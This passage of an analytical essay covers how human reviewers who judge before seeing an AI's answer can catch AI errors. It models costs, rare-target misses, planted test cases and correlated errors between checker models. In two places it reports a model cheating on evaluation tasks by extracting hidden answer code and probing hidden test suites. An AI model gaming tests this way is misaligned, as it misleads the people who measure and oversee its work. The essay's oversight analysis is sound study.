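2. An AI that is right nearly all the time may still make serious errors, and its average accuracy doesn't show how many.
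3. A reviewer who judges first will disagree with the AI more often when it is seriously wrong than when it is right.
4. Someone will act on the disagreement, at a cost lower than the harm it prevents.
5. So judging first can be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy.

Having reviewers judge first can lower accuracy and still save money, because some errors cost much more than others. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases, judging first makes reviewers overturn 30 correct answers, at a cost of $100 each, and catch one error that would have cost $50,000. Accuracy falls by 2.9 percentage points, but the organisation is $47,000 better off.

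Average accuracy is also weak evidence about rare failures. An AI that gets 99% of 1,000 test cases right has made only ten errors, too few to show how often it makes the worst kind. Accuracy scores are even less informative if the AI has learned to pass a check without doing the task properly. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete half of tasks that take a human about 11 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. METR considers neither figure robust.

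A reviewer's approval also serves as a check for errors. If training has rewarded an AI for answers that people approve, its remaining errors may be the ones that look right to people. This gives a reviewer reason to form her own view before reading the AI's answer, provided she can form a good one.

### Disagreement as an alarm

How useful a reviewer's disagreement is as a reason to look again depends on two rates. Let *d* be the chance that she disagrees when the AI is wrong, and *f* the chance that she disagrees when it is right. Then

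odds that the AI is wrong after a disagreement = odds before × *d*/*f*

If a reviewer answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and her errors are unrelated to the AI's, she disagrees with 70% of the AI's wrong answers (*d* = 0.7) and 30% of its right ones (*f* = 0.3). Her disagreement therefore multiplies the odds of an AI error by 2.33.

| AI accuracy | Chance of AI error | After she disagrees | After she agrees | Cases flagged per error found |
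|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 21% | 4.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 5% | 11% | 2.2% | 9 |
| 99% | 1% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 43 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.04% | 429 |

The reviewer flags 70% of the AI's errors in every row. As the AI improves, it makes fewer errors for her to find, but she still wrongly disputes 30% of its correct answers. If a reviewer is right 50% of the time, her disagreement doesn't help identify errors, because she disagrees equally often whether the AI is right or wrong.

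Her flags become much more useful if she flags fewer correct answers. Suppose she flags an answer only when she has a specific reason, such as the daughter's phone call, and so flags half of the AI's errors but only 5% of its correct answers. If the AI is 99% accurate, about one in 11 of her flags then marks a real error, instead of one in 43.

The alarm also works only if someone keeps her first verdict and compares it with the AI's answer. In the witness-statement experiment by Agudo and colleagues, many people gave up a correct verdict after seeing a wrong AI assessment, so a system that stored only final answers would have lost much of the warning. Agudo and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor or committee should examine any discrepancy between the person and the AI.

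They also describe RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it. They change it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Not all of the other 82% are errors, since a high risk can still be below 50%. But whatever the system's real error rate, the officials can be catching mistakes in at most 3.2% of cases.

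### When a second look pays

Looking again has a definite cost, *c*. If the chance that the AI is wrong is *q*, and looking again would avoid a loss of *L* when it is, the expected saving is *qL*. A second look therefore pays when

*q* × *L* > *c*

With the 70% accurate reviewer and a 99% accurate AI, *q* is 2.3% after a disagreement, so a second look is worthwhile if the harm from an error is more than about 43 times the burden of looking. After an agreement, the harm must be more than about 232 times the burden. A hospital should therefore leave the AI's answers alone if the ratio is below 43, look again only at disputed cases if it is between 43 and 232, and look again at every case, whatever the reviewer's first verdict, if it is above 232.

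The reviewer's first judgments also cost money. Suppose each costs $10, a second look costs $50 and always finds the correct answer, and the AI makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. The table compares ways of spending money on reviewing those cases.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Errors found | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate reviewer judges every case, then a second look at disagreements | $25,200 | 7 | $3,600 |
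| 50% accurate reviewer does the same | $35,000 | 5 | $7,000 |
| Second look at 504 random cases | $25,200 | 5 | $5,000 |
| Second look at every case | $50,000 | 10 | $5,000 |

The better reviewer finds two more errors than random selection does for the same money. But looking at every case finds three more errors than she does, at about $8,300 per extra error. If an error costs $100,000, the hospital should look at every case.

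The second look has to be more careful than another blind vote, because in a simulation by Berger and colleagues, blind tiebreakers rejected a wrong AI answer less than half the time.

### When the reviewer misses the serious errors

These calculations assume that the reviewer notices serious errors as often as minor ones. Suppose she disputes 30% of all answers but only 20% of the seriously wrong ones, perhaps because those cases involve a disease she has never seen. Rechecking the cases she disputes would then catch 20% of the serious errors, while rechecking the same number of cases chosen at random would catch 30%.

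Judging first can't help a reviewer notice an error she doesn't know how to recognise. An organisation that wants her to catch serious errors therefore has to measure how well she spots them on her own, because her accuracy on ordinary cases may be misleading.

Rarity can make people miss things they know how to recognise. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005). According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when the target appeared in 1% of images as when it appeared in 50%.

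Later work confirms the effect but disputes some of the reasons for it. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people miss rare targets because they get used to answering "absent" and respond too quickly, and that they miss far fewer if they can correct their answers. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, however, allowing corrections did not remove the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute the misses to lapses of attention.

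*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent" (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The average effect is probably overestimated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

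Experience doesn't seem to protect people. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals. The trade report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common among the cases.

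A particular kind of target can be far rarer than targets in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game. Players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

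Knowing that a target matters doesn't fully make up for its rarity either. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people were better at finding rare targets that earned a larger reward, but when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity had the stronger effect.

People in these experiments generally searched without seeing an AI's answer, so having a reviewer judge first doesn't prevent this kind of miss. It may still help when AI errors are rarer than the condition the reviewer is looking for. Suppose that 20% of scans show a fracture and the AI is wrong about 1% of scans. A reviewer who checks the AI's answers is looking for errors that appear in one scan in 100, and in fewer as the AI improves. A reviewer who judges first is looking for fractures, which appear in one scan in five, so she should be less inclined to assume that there is nothing to find. The search experiments don't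 test this comparison, and the advantage would be smaller for a rare disease, such as cancer in routine screening.

Independent-first review might also make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "absent" when people learned after every image whether they had been right. A reviewer who sees an accurate AI's answer after each judgment gets similar feedback, which usually confirms that nothing was there. Showing her the answers in batches might avoid this, but the pooled evidence on batched feedback comes from a single publication.

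### Measuring skill with planted errors

Serious errors are too rare in real cases to measure how well a reviewer catches them. If an AI makes one in every 1,000 cases, a reviewer would have to judge about 100,000 cases to see 100 of them. A hospital can show a reviewer 100 errors much sooner by mixing in old cases whose correct answers it knows.

Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. The system adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

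To test independent-first review, a hospital should plant cases on which the AI really made a serious error. Changing the AI's answer to a case it got right wouldn't test a reviewer's independent judgment, because she forms it before seeing that answer. The hospital can give the same cases to another group that sees the AI's answers first, then compare how many errors each group catches. It also needs to measure how often each group disputes correct answers, since a reviewer who disputes everything would catch every planted error.

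A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%.

Planted targets may also make people more alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 practice displays with feedback, the students found more of the real targets, with hardly any more false alarms. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it had appeared in the practice displays. Planting familiar kinds of mistakes may therefore do little to prepare reviewers for new kinds.

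Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find more rare targets, including making them respond more slowly. Only bursts of common targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. The evidence therefore supports planted errors more strongly as a measure of skill than as a way to improve it.

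### Judging first on a random sample

An organisation that doesn't want to pay reviewers to judge every case before seeing the AI's answer can have them do so for a random sample. Someone then compares each reviewer's verdict with the AI's and investigates the disagreements. The AI's answer stands unless the investigation finds a mistake in it.

Reviewing a sample catches few errors directly. If an AI judges 100,000 cases a year and makes 100 serious errors, a 5% sample will contain about five of them. A reviewer who notices 70% of serious errors will flag three or four, and the other 96 or so will go through.

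Sampling is more useful for finding faults that recur. Suppose a software update makes the AI miss a certain kind of fracture, and this affects 1% of cases. A sample of about 430 cases gives the same reviewer a 95% chance of flagging at least one of these errors. The hospital can then search its other records for the same fault. If the fault affects only one case in 1,000, the reviewer needs a sample of about 4,300 for the same chance. Random sampling is therefore better suited to a bank that can reopen a wrongly refused loan than to a hospital where the first error could be fatal.

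### Tests, proofs and a second model

Reviewers can check some answers they couldn't have reached alone, for example by multiplying out the proposed factors of 8,051. Tests can show that a program fails even if the reviewer couldn't have written it. But an AI can game the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. Testers therefore have to keep the tests and expected answers out of the AI's reach.

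Formal proofs are harder to game. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step mechanically, so the reviewer only has to check that the proof is of the right theorem. But few medical or legal questions can be put in that form, and AI graders are less dependable. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) finds that most leading models can come close to a human marker's score but that even the strongest seldom match it exactly. A weak AI checker can also miss errors, as a weak human reviewer can. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of step-by-step checking in difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct and missed errors in stronger models' answers.

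A second model can judge every case cheaply, but it may share the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

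Studies from 2026 suggest that using a second model from another company does not guarantee independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better. The error correlation between leading models from different companies averaged 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between leading models and openly available ones was 0.07, but more independent groups of models didn't always produce more accurate majority votes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors came from different families. They gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both got wrong.

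*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions. That figure probably overstates how much their blind spots overlap. If three sensible forecasters all give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three have large errors in the same direction, even if none of them overlooked anything.

A second model catches fewer of the first model's errors when the two tend to make the same mistakes, but it often still flags fewer cases per error caught than a person does. Suppose two models are each right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with an error correlation of 0.42. In 100 cases, the second model will disagree with the first about 5.5 times and catch 2.8 of its five errors. A person who is right 70% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the first model's, will catch 3.5 of the five but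 dispute 32 answers. That is about two flagged cases per error caught for the second model and nine for the person.

Asking more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On Colombian legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

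A different model seems to be a better checker than the one that produced the answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical image questions and found that each accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even though it wasn't told which were its own. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, which may simply have been a better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify some of the records.

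*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper by an independent researcher, shows that when checkers share a blind spot, adding more of them improves reliability only up to a limit. Suppose every available model misses the same 20% of serious errors, and each independently catches 70% of the rest. One model catches 56% of serious errors, two catch 73% and three catch 78%, but no number of models can catch more than 80%. A person who notices half of the errors in that blind spot could raise the limit to 90%, even if she is less accurate than the models on everything else. A hospital would have to test its reviewers on cases that all of its models got wrong to find out whether any of them can do this.
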